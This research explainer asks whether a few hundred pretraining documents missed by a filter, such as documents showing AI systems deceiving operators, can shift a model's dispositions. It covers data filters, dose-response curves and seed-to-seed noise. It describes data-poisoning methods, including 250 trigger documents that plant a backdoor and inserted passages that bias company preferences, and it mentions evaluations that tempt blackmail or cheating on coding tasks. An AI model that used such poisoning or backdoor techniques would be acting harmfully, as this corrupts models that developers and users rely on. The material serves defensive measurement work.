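# Detecting small disposition shifts caused by a few hundred pretraining documents

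## What is being measured

A large language model learns to write by training on text, most of it from the public web. Besides grammar and facts, it acquires dispositions, which are general tendencies that show across many ordinary prompts. For example, a model might recommend one brand of running shoe more often than another, or pick the harmful option in some share of the dilemmas researchers give it. Researchers express a disposition as a rate or an average score. Training corpora hold at least hundreds of millions of documents, far more than anyone can read. If a few hundred of them push in the same direction, they might shift a disposition slightly, and it is not obvious how anyone would detect the change.

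### From raw text to assistant

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, takes most of the computing and supplies most of the model's knowledge. The model starts with random weights (the adjustable numbers inside it, also called parameters) and predicts each next token in general text. After every batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Institute of Foundation Models, describes six open models. The largest has 375 billion parameters and trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and four smaller ones trained on 22 trillion each.

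Midtraining continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more selective body of text. Liu, Neubig and Xiong point out in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) that the term has no standard definition. They use it for an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than the fine-tuning that follows, which mixes specialised material such as code, mathematics and instructions into the general text. For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, this phase used about 1.9 trillion tokens.

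Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually combines supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, with preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks. These stages use much less data than pretraining, but they can shift a disposition considerably. Parikh, in *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), tracked brand recommendations through three open training pipelines. When the choice was between the better-known market leader and the brand that most current assistants pick, the models already gave the latter a 54 to 63% chance after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning mostly left that figure unchanged, and preference optimisation raised it by 11 to 24 percentage points. Any claim about a disposition therefore has to include the training stage at which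 it was measured.

Training software picks a model's starting weights at random and shuffles the order of the text. A single number, the seed, fixes both choices, so training on the same data with a different seed gives a different model. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each run as one draw from the distribution of models that the same corpus could have produced.

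A pretraining filter removes unwanted documents from the corpus before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues built one to remove biology text relevant to weapons. The filter kept every document with fewer than two suspicious terms from a keyword list, about 92% of the pretraining corpus. In the two-step version, a classifier (a small model that sorts text) then scored the remaining documents, and the filter removed those above a threshold. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic describe a similar procedure in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) and suggest extending it from weapons knowledge to documents that encourage scheming, deception or sabotage by AI systems.

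Filters miss some unwanted documents, and how many they miss depends on the threshold. Glarou and Jaggi, in *DETER* (2026), used medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At a cautious threshold, 94% of the documents their classifier selected were medical, but it found only 51% of the medical documents. The threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus. At the threshold that caught 99%, more than half of what they discarded was not medical. Even a filter that catches 99% of unwanted documents would leave 300 in a corpus that contained 30,000. Error rates from a test set may also overstate how well a filter works. When Chen and colleagues added their best-scoring classifier as a second check, the combined filter did not reduce the model's weapons knowledge.

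Suppose a developer learns after training that the filter missed a few hundred documents in which AI systems lie to their operators and get away with it. The model was expensive to train and seems to behave normally. The question is whether the documents changed it.

### What documents can leave behind

One possibility is that the model remembers the text or a fact in it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), trained 400 small models on each of three datasets, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. Models trained on one of those documents, a soup recipe, predicted its tokens with an accuracy about 58 percentage points higher than models that had not seen it. Each model went through its data 60 times, which makes memorising much easier than in ordinary pretraining. Anyone who has the document can look for this kind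 of trace by testing the model on the document's text or facts.

A triggered backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular string or cue. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues inserted training documents in which a trigger phrase comes just before gibberish. The resulting models wrote normally until the phrase appeared, then produced gibberish. In models of up to 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were enough to cause this. An ordinary evaluation can miss such a backdoor because none of its prompts contain the phrase.

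A disposition shift is a change in how often a model favours one kind of answer, so it can't be found by searching for a particular phrase. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), inserted short texts that favour one company over a rival, using pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. They then wrote two versions of 20 statements that were not among the inserted texts, swapping the company names, and counted how often the model gave the favoured company's version the higher probability. Tice, Radmard and colleagues, in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), measured something closer to the developer's concern. They wrote 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action, and recorded how often a model chose the misaligned one. A single answer in tests like these can't reveal a shift, because a model that picks the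 misaligned action 46% of the time produces much the same transcripts as one that picks it 45% of the time.

What a model remembers from its training documents can also be mistaken for a disposition. Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about misbehaving AI systems, and the rate of misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51% on scenarios the documents were written to match. On scenarios with no matching documents, the rate stayed at 40%. The extra documents evidently taught the model about particular situations, but the stricter test, which uses the unmatched scenarios, showed no change in its general tendency.

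### The shift as a counterfactual

Write C for the training corpus without the documents, D for the documents, s for the seed, and B for the behaviour score of the finished model, such as the share of scenarios in which it picks the harmful action. The disposition shift is

Δ = E[ B(C + D, s) ] − E[ B(C, s) ]

where E stands for the average over seeds. It is the expected score with the documents minus the expected score without them. Zhang and colleagues defined memorisation by a difference of the same form, except that their score was the model's accuracy on the document itself. Here the score comes from prompts that need have nothing to do with the documents. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call such a difference in averages the mean influence. They also found training examples, in a small image-recognition task, that changed the spread of outcomes between runs a lot and the average very little.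 Δ would miss an effect of that sort.

Removing documents to make the "without" corpus shortens it, so experimenters normally add other text in their place. Chen and colleagues kept the number of examples equal, and O'Brien and colleagues kept the number of tokens equal. The added text becomes part of the comparison, so a shift relative to ordinary web pages is a different quantity from a shift relative to stories about helpful robots.

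A developer with one finished model has one value of B(C + D, s), for one seed. That value is a single draw from the distribution behind the first average, and the developer has no data for the second average. Suppose the model picks the harmful action in 46% of scenarios. Without the documents, the figure might have been 45%, 46% or 47%. More test prompts do not help, because they only make the 46% estimate more precise. Published error bars call for the same caution. Those of Tice and colleagues, for example, cover eight variations of the prompt format but not variation between seeds.

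Training a second model without the documents gives a first estimate of the missing term. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on private text that models memorise, shows that one with-and-without pair gives an unbiased estimate of this type of effect, but a noisy one because training is random. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, and the runs are independent, the difference between two models has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. Averaging over n models on each side reduces this to σ × √(2/n), but the extra runs require a lot of compute. A single run of the 6.9-billion-parameter models that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 H100 hours, so ten seeds on each side would take about 400,000.

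A narrower question is how much the documents changed one particular model's score, compared with the same run and seed without them. *MAGIC* (2025), a paper on tracing model behaviour to training data, calls this single-model data attribution and notes that the usual methods instead estimate how a newly trained model would behave on average. In the notation above, the single-model effect is B(C + D, s) − B(C, s) for one particular seed s, and its average over seeds is Δ. A worried developer may well care more about the single-model effect, but it combines the general effect of the documents with chance effects specific to one run, so another seed could give a result with the opposite sign.

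### Existence, size and source

The question "Did the documents change the model?" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Showing that a shift exists requires a larger gap between models trained with and without the documents than differences in seed alone would plausibly produce. A gap that large may still be too small to matter. An experiment that finds no such gap may simply have had too few runs.

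Estimating the size of a shift requires an error range and a scale for interpreting the number. The filter that Chen and colleagues chose lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related science from 33.7% to 30.8%, each give or take 0.4 points. (This is a capability rather than a disposition, but the arithmetic is the same.) The drop is 2.9 percentage points, or a third of the model's margin over the 25% that guessing would yield. Both figures are correct but give very different impressions, and the headline uses the second.

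Training-data attribution methods try to identify the documents responsible for a behaviour by scoring how much each one contributed to it. These methods rank some document first even when there is no shift to explain. A large and fairly well-measured shift can also lack an obvious source in the training data. In one of the pipelines that Parikh studied, preference optimisation raised the favoured brand's share by 24 points, with a 90% interval from 16 to 33. Parikh then searched the 260,000 answer pairs used in that stage for brand advice in the same categories. The favoured brand was named three times in the better answers and once in the worse ones. Parikh suspects that the models that judged the answers passed on their own brand preferences, but the search could not establish this.

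### How little text a few hundred documents are

The dose is the amount of inserted text that a model saw, and describing it requires the number of documents, the number of tokens, and the share of all training tokens. The backdoor documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train their 13-billion-parameter model, or about one token in 620,000. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for their 600-million-parameter model, more than twenty times the share. In a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, like the one used to train four of the *K2-Horizon* models, they would be about one token in 52 million.

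Most experiments on dispositions have used far more text than the 420,000 tokens above. Tice and colleagues cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9% with documents about well-behaved AI systems, but used about 5.5 billion tokens of them, which is about 1% of the training text and 13,000 times as many tokens. Graf and colleagues went as low as 0.001% of the training text, which is still six times the 0.00016% share. The two doses are close in tokens because the largest model in the company experiments was small and trained on roughly 52 billion tokens, 0.001% of which is 520,000. But those tokens came from only 40 short texts, each repeated hundreds of times, so the dose is not equivalent to 250 separate documents.

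## How large a shift small doses produce

The company-preference experiment of Graf and colleagues comes closest to testing a few hundred documents. Each inserted passage was a question with an answer that favoured one company, for reasons such as safety, cost or comfort. There were 40 passages for each of three pairs of rival companies, and another 20 for the test. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. At each size, they compared training on a clean corpus with training on corpora in which the passages made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens.

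Even the lowest rate seems to have shifted the models. After pretraining, the smallest model scored 58.3% in favour of the promoted company, compared with 55.3% with clean text, a shift of 3.0 percentage points. The largest scored 63.7%, compared with 52.5%, a shift of 11.2 points.

The 3-point shift is weak evidence on its own. The test has only 60 statements across the three pairs of companies, so 3 points equals about two changed answers, and the study gives no error bars. The overall pattern is more convincing because the shift grew with every step up in model size at the lowest rate, and with each increase in the rate at every model size.

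### Passages or percentages

A rate of 0.001% means very different amounts of text for different models. Graf and colleagues trained their models on about 40 tokens per parameter, which came to about 2.6 billion tokens for the smallest. At 0.001%, the lowest rate, about 26,000 of those tokens were inserted text. The inserted passages average 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so this is some 500 passages, with each of the 40 originals appearing about 13 times. The largest model was trained on twenty times as much text, so the same rate gave it about 10,000 passages.

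The table below lists ten of the fifteen results by number of inserted tokens, which can be calculated from the model sizes and the rates. Shifts are in percentage points.

| Inserted tokens | Parameters | Share of training tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 60,000 | 150 million | 0.001% | +4.7 | +3.1 |
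| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 1.04 million | 260 million | 0.01% | +15.1 | +2.9 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 2.84 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |

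The other five results, all from doses above 5 million tokens, lie between +18.7 and +20.7 after pretraining.

In this order the shifts after pretraining rise almost steadily, although the share of the corpus jumps up and down. The clearest comparison is between 260,000 tokens in the smallest model and 284,000 in the 709-million-parameter model. The shares differ by a factor of ten, yet the shifts are 9.5 and 11.1 points. At ten times those doses, the same two models shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points. By contrast, a fixed share of 0.001% goes with anything from 3.0 to 11.2 points. A simple formula that ignores both the share and the model size fits the results well:

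shift = 20 × T / (T + 200,000)

where T is the number of inserted tokens. It comes within 2 points of fourteen of the fifteen results. The exception is the lowest dose in the largest model, where the formula gives 14.4 points and the measured shift was 11.2. This is a calculation from the published scores and not a formula that Graf and colleagues proposed.

The number of inserted tokens therefore seems to matter more than their share, but the experiment isn't conclusive because its larger models also trained on more text. Perhaps a smaller share does weaken the effect, and larger models make up for it by learning more from each passage. Testing this would require training models of one size on corpora of different lengths that contain the same passages. The result would matter to a developer with a few hundred stray documents, because if only the number counts, 500 passages would have the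 same effect among 15 trillion tokens as among 2.6 billion.

Ordinary documents would probably cause smaller shifts per token than these passages. Every sentence in the passages is an argument for one company over its rival, whereas a long web page might contain a single line of praise. The test also resembles the training text, with the same kind of question about the same companies and, for the pretrained models, the same layout. Repeating the passages could produce a larger or smaller shift than using 500 different ones, since copies are easier to memorise but different passages would give more varied reasons.

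### What instruction tuning leaves

The shifts were much smaller after post-training, which is the stage at which most users meet a model. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned every model on ordinary chat and safety examples that included none of the inserted passages. At the lowest rate, the shift fell from 3.0 to 1.8 points in the smallest model and from 11.2 to 2.3 in the largest. The dose also no longer mattered much. In the largest model, a hundred times as many passages left a shift of 2.6 points instead of 2.3. In the 709-million-parameter model, the highest dose left the smallest shift, 0.9 points. Differences this small may well be noise. All fifteen shifts are positive, which suggests that some effect remained, but the three results at each size are measured against the same clean score, so an unusually low clean score would inflate all three.

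The layout of the passages may also affect how much of the shift remains after tuning. At the highest dose, passages that labelled each question "Q" and each answer "A" shifted the largest model by 19.3 points before tuning and 2.2 points after. When the researchers removed the labels, the shifts were 18.2 and −0.3 points.

In the pipelines that Parikh studied, supervised fine-tuning left brand preferences almost unchanged and preference optimisation then strengthened them, so fine-tuning does not always remove most of a shift.

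### A broader disposition and a much larger dose

Tice and colleagues tested a broader disposition than a preference between two named companies, but their dose was far larger. They based 2,671 of their test scenarios on articles and podcasts about AI safety. For each of these, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI system takes the aligned action and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one, or about 2 million tokens in each direction. The other 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook and had no matching documents. A dose of 300 documents would be roughly a tenth of what the models wrote in one direction for a single scenario.

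The aligned documents cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the matched scenarios and from 40% to 6% on the others, so the model had evidently learned something more general than the answers to particular scenarios. The same amount of misaligned text raised the rate by 6 percentage points on the matched scenarios and did not change it on the others.

One possible reason is that the web already contains so much about dangerous AI systems that another 5.5 billion tokens add little. Results from another model are consistent with this. When the researchers filtered most text about AI, roughly 46 billion tokens, out of its pretraining data, misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31% on the matched scenarios and from 40% to 22% on the others. If existing text already produces most of the effect that such text can have, a few hundred more documents about lying AI systems are unlikely to change much.

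The timing of the documents also matters, so a token count alone doesn't fully describe a dose. Tice and colleagues also trained a model on misaligned documents only during midtraining, using about 500 million tokens of them instead of 5.5 billion. It picked the misaligned action in 67% of the matched scenarios and 60% of the unmatched ones. Another model was trained on the same amount of misaligned text in a final stage of 1 billion tokens, half of which came from these documents, and its rates were 73.5% and 68%. Both models shifted much more than the one trained on such documents throughout, despite using less than a tenth of the misaligned text.

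The type of text also matters. Tice and colleagues added about 880 million tokens of fiction to midtraining, including classic novels rewritten to feature a kind and steadfast AI companion. The fiction reduced misaligned choices much less than the documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations did. Tice and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the fiction is plot and scenery, or because a model of this size can't generalise from everyday kindness to high-stakes decisions.

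### Whether large shifts survive post-training

Tice and colleagues then put their models through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. Afterwards, when told only that it was an AI assistant, the model with ordinary pretraining data picked the misaligned action in 41% of the matched scenarios. The model that had seen aligned documents throughout did so in 12%, so a large part of that shift survived. But the model that had seen misaligned documents throughout did so in 27%, less often than the model with ordinary data. The unmatched scenarios show the same reversal, with 19% against 39%. The reason is unclear. When the misaligned documents came late, the shift kept its original direction, and the rate on matched scenarios was about 47%. A shift measured after pretraining can therefore shrink, disappear or change sign before anyone uses the model.

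OpenAI's later paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used the same documents but more demanding post-training. It started with a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. One copy was trained on 230,000 of the aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misaligned documents, and a third skipped this stage. The researchers then trained all three to reason through problems in mathematics, coding and question answering. They left out safety training, which could have hidden or enlarged a difference.

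The three copies ranked in the expected order on the multiple-choice scenarios, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on scenarios without matching documents. The other tests resembled the documents less. The copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same in five of seven chat tests. In the other two, the aligned copy did better in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, while the misaligned copy did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly on agentic tasks, such as coding problems that the model can only pass by cheating.

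Both trained copies also did at least as well as the untrained one on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that documents about alignment may make the subject more prominent for the model, regardless of how the AI systems in them behave. If the experiment had compared only the aligned and untrained copies, the improvement would have seemed to come from the good examples, even though bad examples also produced it. Even with 230,000 documents, nearly 800 times as many as 300, the content made a consistent difference only on questions that resembled the documents.

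### Between a million and a billion tokens

Two studies from September 2026 varied the dose of midtraining text. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI dispatchers choose crews for trading ships. Some documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others described dispatchers who always pick the cheapest crew. After midtraining on one kind of document, each model learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest. The researchers then tested the models on cases where the charter and the price favored different crews. Control models had seen unrelated text instead.

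After training on 1 million tokens of charter documents, a 12-billion-parameter model followed the charter in 18% of the conflicting cases, against 21% for its control. With 5 million tokens the figures were 39% and 29%, with 19 million they were 49% and 18%, and with 50 million they were 65% and 22%. The controls range from 18% to 29%, so the 10-point gap at 5 million tokens could be chance, but the gaps at 19 and 50 million are too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. A 4-billion-parameter model showed no effect even with 50 million tokens. A 110-billion-parameter model followed the charter in 90% of cases after 190 million tokens and 89% after 1 billion, so the additional text did not increase the rate.

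Much of the effect came from documents that worked through a decision step by step. When Baines and colleagues replaced these with general descriptions of charter-following, keeping the total at 50 million tokens, the 12-billion-parameter model followed the charter in 37% of cases instead of 65%. A stray document may well describe a behaviour without demonstrating it, which this result suggests would give it less influence.

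The same study also shows that a small number of texts can have a large effect at the end of training. For the large model that had seen 190 million tokens of charter documents, the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples so that they favoured the cheapest crew. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%. Those 164 texts had three advantages that a few hundred pretraining documents lack: they came last, the model went through them more than once, and they demonstrated exactly the choice that the test measured.

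O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested whether midtraining could limit the damage from later training on harmful examples. Their documents describe AI systems that behave unsafely only when a special marker appears in their instructions. The researchers trained nine 120-billion-parameter models on 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens of these documents, then fine-tuned each model on dangerous advice with the marker present and tested it with the marker absent.

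Ten million tokens of the documents had little effect. The best result came at 300 million tokens, where the models gave misaligned responses in 19% of the broader tests, compared with 41% in the main experiment for similar models without the documents. At 1.8 billion tokens the rate rose to 26%. The researchers suspect that with so much text, the many examples of misbehaviour become more prominent than the condition attached to them. These figures show that an effect can weaken as the dose grows, but they don't translate directly into the size of a disposition shift, because they measure how well the documents contain the effect of later training.

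### Three possible dose curves

Extrapolating from these experiments to 300 documents requires some idea of how the shift depends on the dose. There are three simple possibilities. In the formulas, T is again the number of inserted tokens.

- With a proportional curve, shift = k × T for some constant k. Half the documents produce half the shift, and no dose is too small to have an effect.
- With a threshold curve, the shift is close to zero until T reaches some value, and then rises quickly.
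- With a saturating curve, shift = M × T / (T + h). Here M is the largest possible shift and h is the dose that produces half of it. Small doses act almost proportionally, and large ones add less and less.

Graf and colleagues' results from before instruction tuning look like a saturating curve with M at about 20 points and h at about 200,000 tokens. A proportional curve fits them badly. In their smallest model, the highest dose produced a shift of 18.6 points. If the shift were proportional to dose, a hundredth of that dose would have produced 0.19 points, but it produced 3.0, about sixteen times as much.

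A saturating curve with M at 55 points and h at 15 million tokens fits the ship-dispatch results of Baines and colleagues about as well as a threshold somewhere between 1 and 5 million tokens. The curve gives shifts of 3, 14, 31 and 42 points at the four doses, and the measured gaps between the charter models and their controls were −3, 10, 31 and 43. Because the controls vary by as much as 11 points, a true shift of 3 points would be undetectable. An apparent threshold may just be the dose at which a smoothly growing shift exceeds the noise.

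In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) give more direct evidence of sudden change. They continued pretraining existing models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text that only restated 52 facts, in true or false versions. A false version might say that the tiger is the fastest animal. The models' preference for the true answers stayed level for long stretches and then dropped abruptly. When every statement was false, the first visible change came after about 1,000 training steps. The paper puts this at about 100,000 tokens, although its batch settings imply up to a million.

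These jumps happened within single training runs, but across the finished models, the preference for false answers rose nearly in proportion to the share of false statements. Models preferred the false answer 5 to 9% of the time when 10% of the statements were false, 27 to 33% when half were, and 55 to 64% when 90% or more were. Share can therefore matter after all, if it means the share of text on the same subject and not the share of the whole corpus. When Churina and colleagues mixed the two kinds of statement, the false ones competed with true ones about the same facts. General web text contains little about whether pilots prefer Boeing or Airbus, so a few hundred passages on that question face little competition. It contains much more about how AI systems behave, so passages on that subject would face more.

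A forced choice between two answers can also make a gradual change look sudden. The score changes only when the false answer becomes more probable than the true one, so the false answer's probability can climb for a long time without affecting the score. If the two probabilities are already close, a small shift can flip the answer. A test with many such close pairs will therefore register a small dose much sooner than a test in which one option is far more probable.

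### Why 1% of the training text is a poor guide

If the developer's 300 documents average about 730 tokens, like those in the study by Tice and colleagues, they contain about 220,000 tokens in total. The aligned documents in that study contained about 5.5 billion tokens and moved the rate of misaligned choices by 36 points on matched scenarios. The three curves can all pass through that one result, but they imply very different shifts for 300 documents of the same kind.

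On a proportional curve the shift would be 0.0014 percentage points, far less than one changed answer in the test's 4,174 scenarios. On a threshold curve it would be zero, unless the threshold lies below 220,000 tokens. On a saturating curve the shift depends on h. An h of 15 million tokens, which fits the ship-dispatch results, would give a shift of about 0.5 points, and an h of 200,000, which fits the company preferences, would give about 19. There is no particular reason to expect either value to apply to a different disposition in a different model. A single experiment at 1% of the training text can't narrow this range, because it doesn't show the shape of the curve at smaller doses.

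In the company-preference experiment, the only one of these that reached doses of a few hundred short passages, the proportional estimate was too low by a factor of sixteen. A saturating curve, however, might give too high an estimate for the developer's documents, for three reasons. The documents are scattered across pretraining, where the same text had much less effect than it did in the last stages. They show AI systems behaving badly, and even 5.5 billion tokens of such text did not change the results in the unmatched scenarios. Any shift they caused would also have to survive post-training.

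## How much models differ when the data are the same

Estimates of the effect of 300 documents from the three dose curves range from zero to many percentage points. Whether such a shift is detectable depends on run-to-run variation, which is how much models differ when their training data are identical. This variation has several causes in training, and testing adds more noise.

### Chance in training

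Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, separated the effects of the starting weights and the data order by training models of 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. They varied both across five models, only the starting weights across another five, and only the data order across five more. The standard deviation of the models' loss (their average prediction error per token on unseen text) was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order varied.

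Varying either source alone produced nearly the full spread. If the two sources added up, varying both would have given about 0.0105. Training seems to amplify any small early difference until the models are about as far apart as they will get. Fixing the starting weights therefore gains very little if the data are still reshuffled.

Even the same seed does not guarantee the same model. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change between runs. Because the hardware rounds each partial sum, the totals differ slightly, and training can amplify these differences too. To measure how much this matters, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used public 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 different datasets with three seeds each. They gave every model the same safety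 training with each of two post-training seeds, producing 150 models, and recorded how often each one failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests wrapped in text meant to get past a refusal).

For one of the datasets, they also repeated a pretraining run twice with its original seed. Per-prompt failure rates had a correlation of 0.985 between models built on the same pretraining run, and 0.814 between models from runs with different seeds. The repeats with the same seed reached only 0.844, which closed less than a fifth of the gap. Reusing the seed is therefore not enough to produce a twin run. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) made their training software fully deterministic, so that each pair of runs was bit-for-bit identical until the inserted text appeared.

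Hardware may matter less in short training stages. *LODESTAR* (2026) reports that repeating a 300-step reinforcement-learning run with the same training file changed the average score by 0.1 points, though it was repeated only once. The standard deviation across three data seeds was 0.5 points.

The random seed used in post-training also makes models differ. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in their models' overall failure rates to the pretraining dataset, 32% to the particular pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. These shares are rough (the interval for the pretraining run, for example, goes from 16% to 59%). Taken at face value, they mean that over a third of the variance among models with the same pretraining data came from post-training, where the seed only changed the order of the examples. Repeating post-training several times on each pretrained model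 and averaging the scores would remove some of this noise, and it takes little compute compared with pretraining.

### Chance in testing

A test contains a small sample of the scenarios that researchers could have written. If a model picks the harmful action in a share p of all possible scenarios, its score on a test of m scenarios has a sampling standard deviation of about √(p(1 − p)/m). When p is 45%, this is 6.4 percentage points with 60 scenarios and 1.6 points with 1,000.

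Models usually pick each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can also get different answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports 20 evaluations of each of nine unchanged models on mathematics tests. The standard deviations of the scores ranged from 5 to 15 points and were largest on tests with only 30 or 40 questions. Drawing several answers per prompt reduces this noise. Always taking the most probable token also reduces it, but people rarely use models with that setting, and models may behave differently under it.

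Then a person or a program has to grade the answers. Chang and colleagues used a classifier that labels each answer as a refusal or not. According to its labels, the models failed to refuse 52.8% of the time. The researchers checked a sample of the labels and lowered the figure to 27.8%, because the classifier had missed many refusals.

An error like this doesn't cancel when researchers compare two models. Suppose the classifier recognises every answer that is not a refusal but misses a fixed share of refusals. It would have to miss about 35% of refusals to turn 27.8% into 52.8%. A true shift of 1 point would then be measured as only 0.65 points, because the classifier already counts many of the affected answers as failures. If the inserted documents also change how a model words its refusals, the classifier's error rate could change, which would look like a disposition shift even if there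 was none.

### Why more prompts are not enough

For a test with m prompts, the variance of one run's score is

Var(B) = σ² + v/m

where σ is the standard deviation between runs that an endless test would show, and v is the variance that each prompt contributes, including the randomness of the sampled answers. The first term is run-to-run variance and the second is sampling variance. More prompts shrink only the second.

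The table below assumes a σ of 2 points, a rate of 45% and one answer per prompt. The σ value is illustrative, not measured.

| Test prompts | Sampling standard deviation (points) | Standard deviation of one run's score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 4,174 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Increasing the number of prompts from 60 to 1,000 helps a lot, but there is almost no benefit in expanding the 4,174-prompt test that Tice and colleagues wrote to 100,000 prompts.

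*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) shows that sampling error alone can be misleading. The researchers fine-tuned a model of about 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek and compared training recipes by their scores on 1,000 questions. They estimated the sampling error for a test of that size at ±3.4 points. Then they trained one recipe three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range of 7.7 points was larger than every difference between recipes that they had interpreted, and they withdrew five conclusions.

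The paper describes the training variance as roughly twice the sampling error, but that ratio compares standard deviations, not variances. The three scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. If ±3.4 points is the usual 95% margin, the sampling standard deviation is about 1.7 points, so the run-to-run variance is about six times the sampling variance. Three runs are too few to estimate this precisely, and the 95% interval for the run-to-run standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

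Researchers who can't afford to retrain a model sometimes sample new answers from one they already have. *SHARD* (2026), a paper on safety training, does this five times per prompt and acknowledges that it is no substitute for training with several seeds. Resampling gives information about part of v in the formula above, but none about σ.

### How large the spread is

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes what is probably the largest public set of repeated pretraining runs. It has 50 runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all trained on the same collection of English text. Accuracy on standard tests was mostly consistent between seeds, except in two of the ten largest models, whose loss had suddenly jumped during training. If outliers are that common, an experiment with three runs per condition has a fair chance of including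 one. In the Greek experiment, the single bad run lowered the average of the three by about 2.5 points.

Models with similar average scores can also give different answers to many individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of models that differed only in seed. Agreement settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gender bias scores varied much more between seeds than accuracy did. They suspect that the bias tests are unreliable, because they have too few items or badly written ones, and that the models' actual biases differ less than the scores. An unreliable test would still make a small shift as hard to detect as real differences between seeds would.

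Scores averaged over many tasks vary less between seeds. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), which covers 36 pretraining runs, reports a standard deviation between seeds of at most 0.66 points for a seven-task average. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained five seeds on each of two datasets and found standard deviations of about 0.4 points for a 22-task average. A disposition is usually measured by a single score, so it does not benefit from this averaging.

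Few studies have measured alignment or bias scores across seeds, especially pretraining seeds. The best available figure comes from Chang and colleagues. A single model's failure rate estimated the average for its pretraining dataset with a standard error of 3.44 points, several times the spread of the capability averages. With three pretraining runs per dataset, the standard error fell to 1.99 points, as dividing by √3 predicts. The average rates for the 25 datasets had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, so comparing one model from each of two datasets put the datasets in the wrong order 23% of the time. Those were entire datasets with different sources and filters, and a few hundred documents would normally make a much smaller difference.

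The other measurements vary only the fine-tuning seed:

- *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) covers agreement with Democratic positions in three models and five training methods. The typical standard deviation over three seeds was between 1.2 and 7.6 points, depending on the model and the method.
- *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) covers cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a question is framed. For some biases, certain seeds gave scores near zero and others much higher ones.
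- *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers harmful answers in groups of five models that differ only in seed. Fine-tuning increased harmfulness in every case, so that effect was large enough to see despite the variation in the scores.

Noise also depends on the behaviour, so σ measured for one disposition can't be assumed to hold for another. The three Greek models whose accuracy varied by 7.7 points all reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was between 132 and 152 words long. But the share of answers that didn't follow the requested format was 10%, 41% and 3%.

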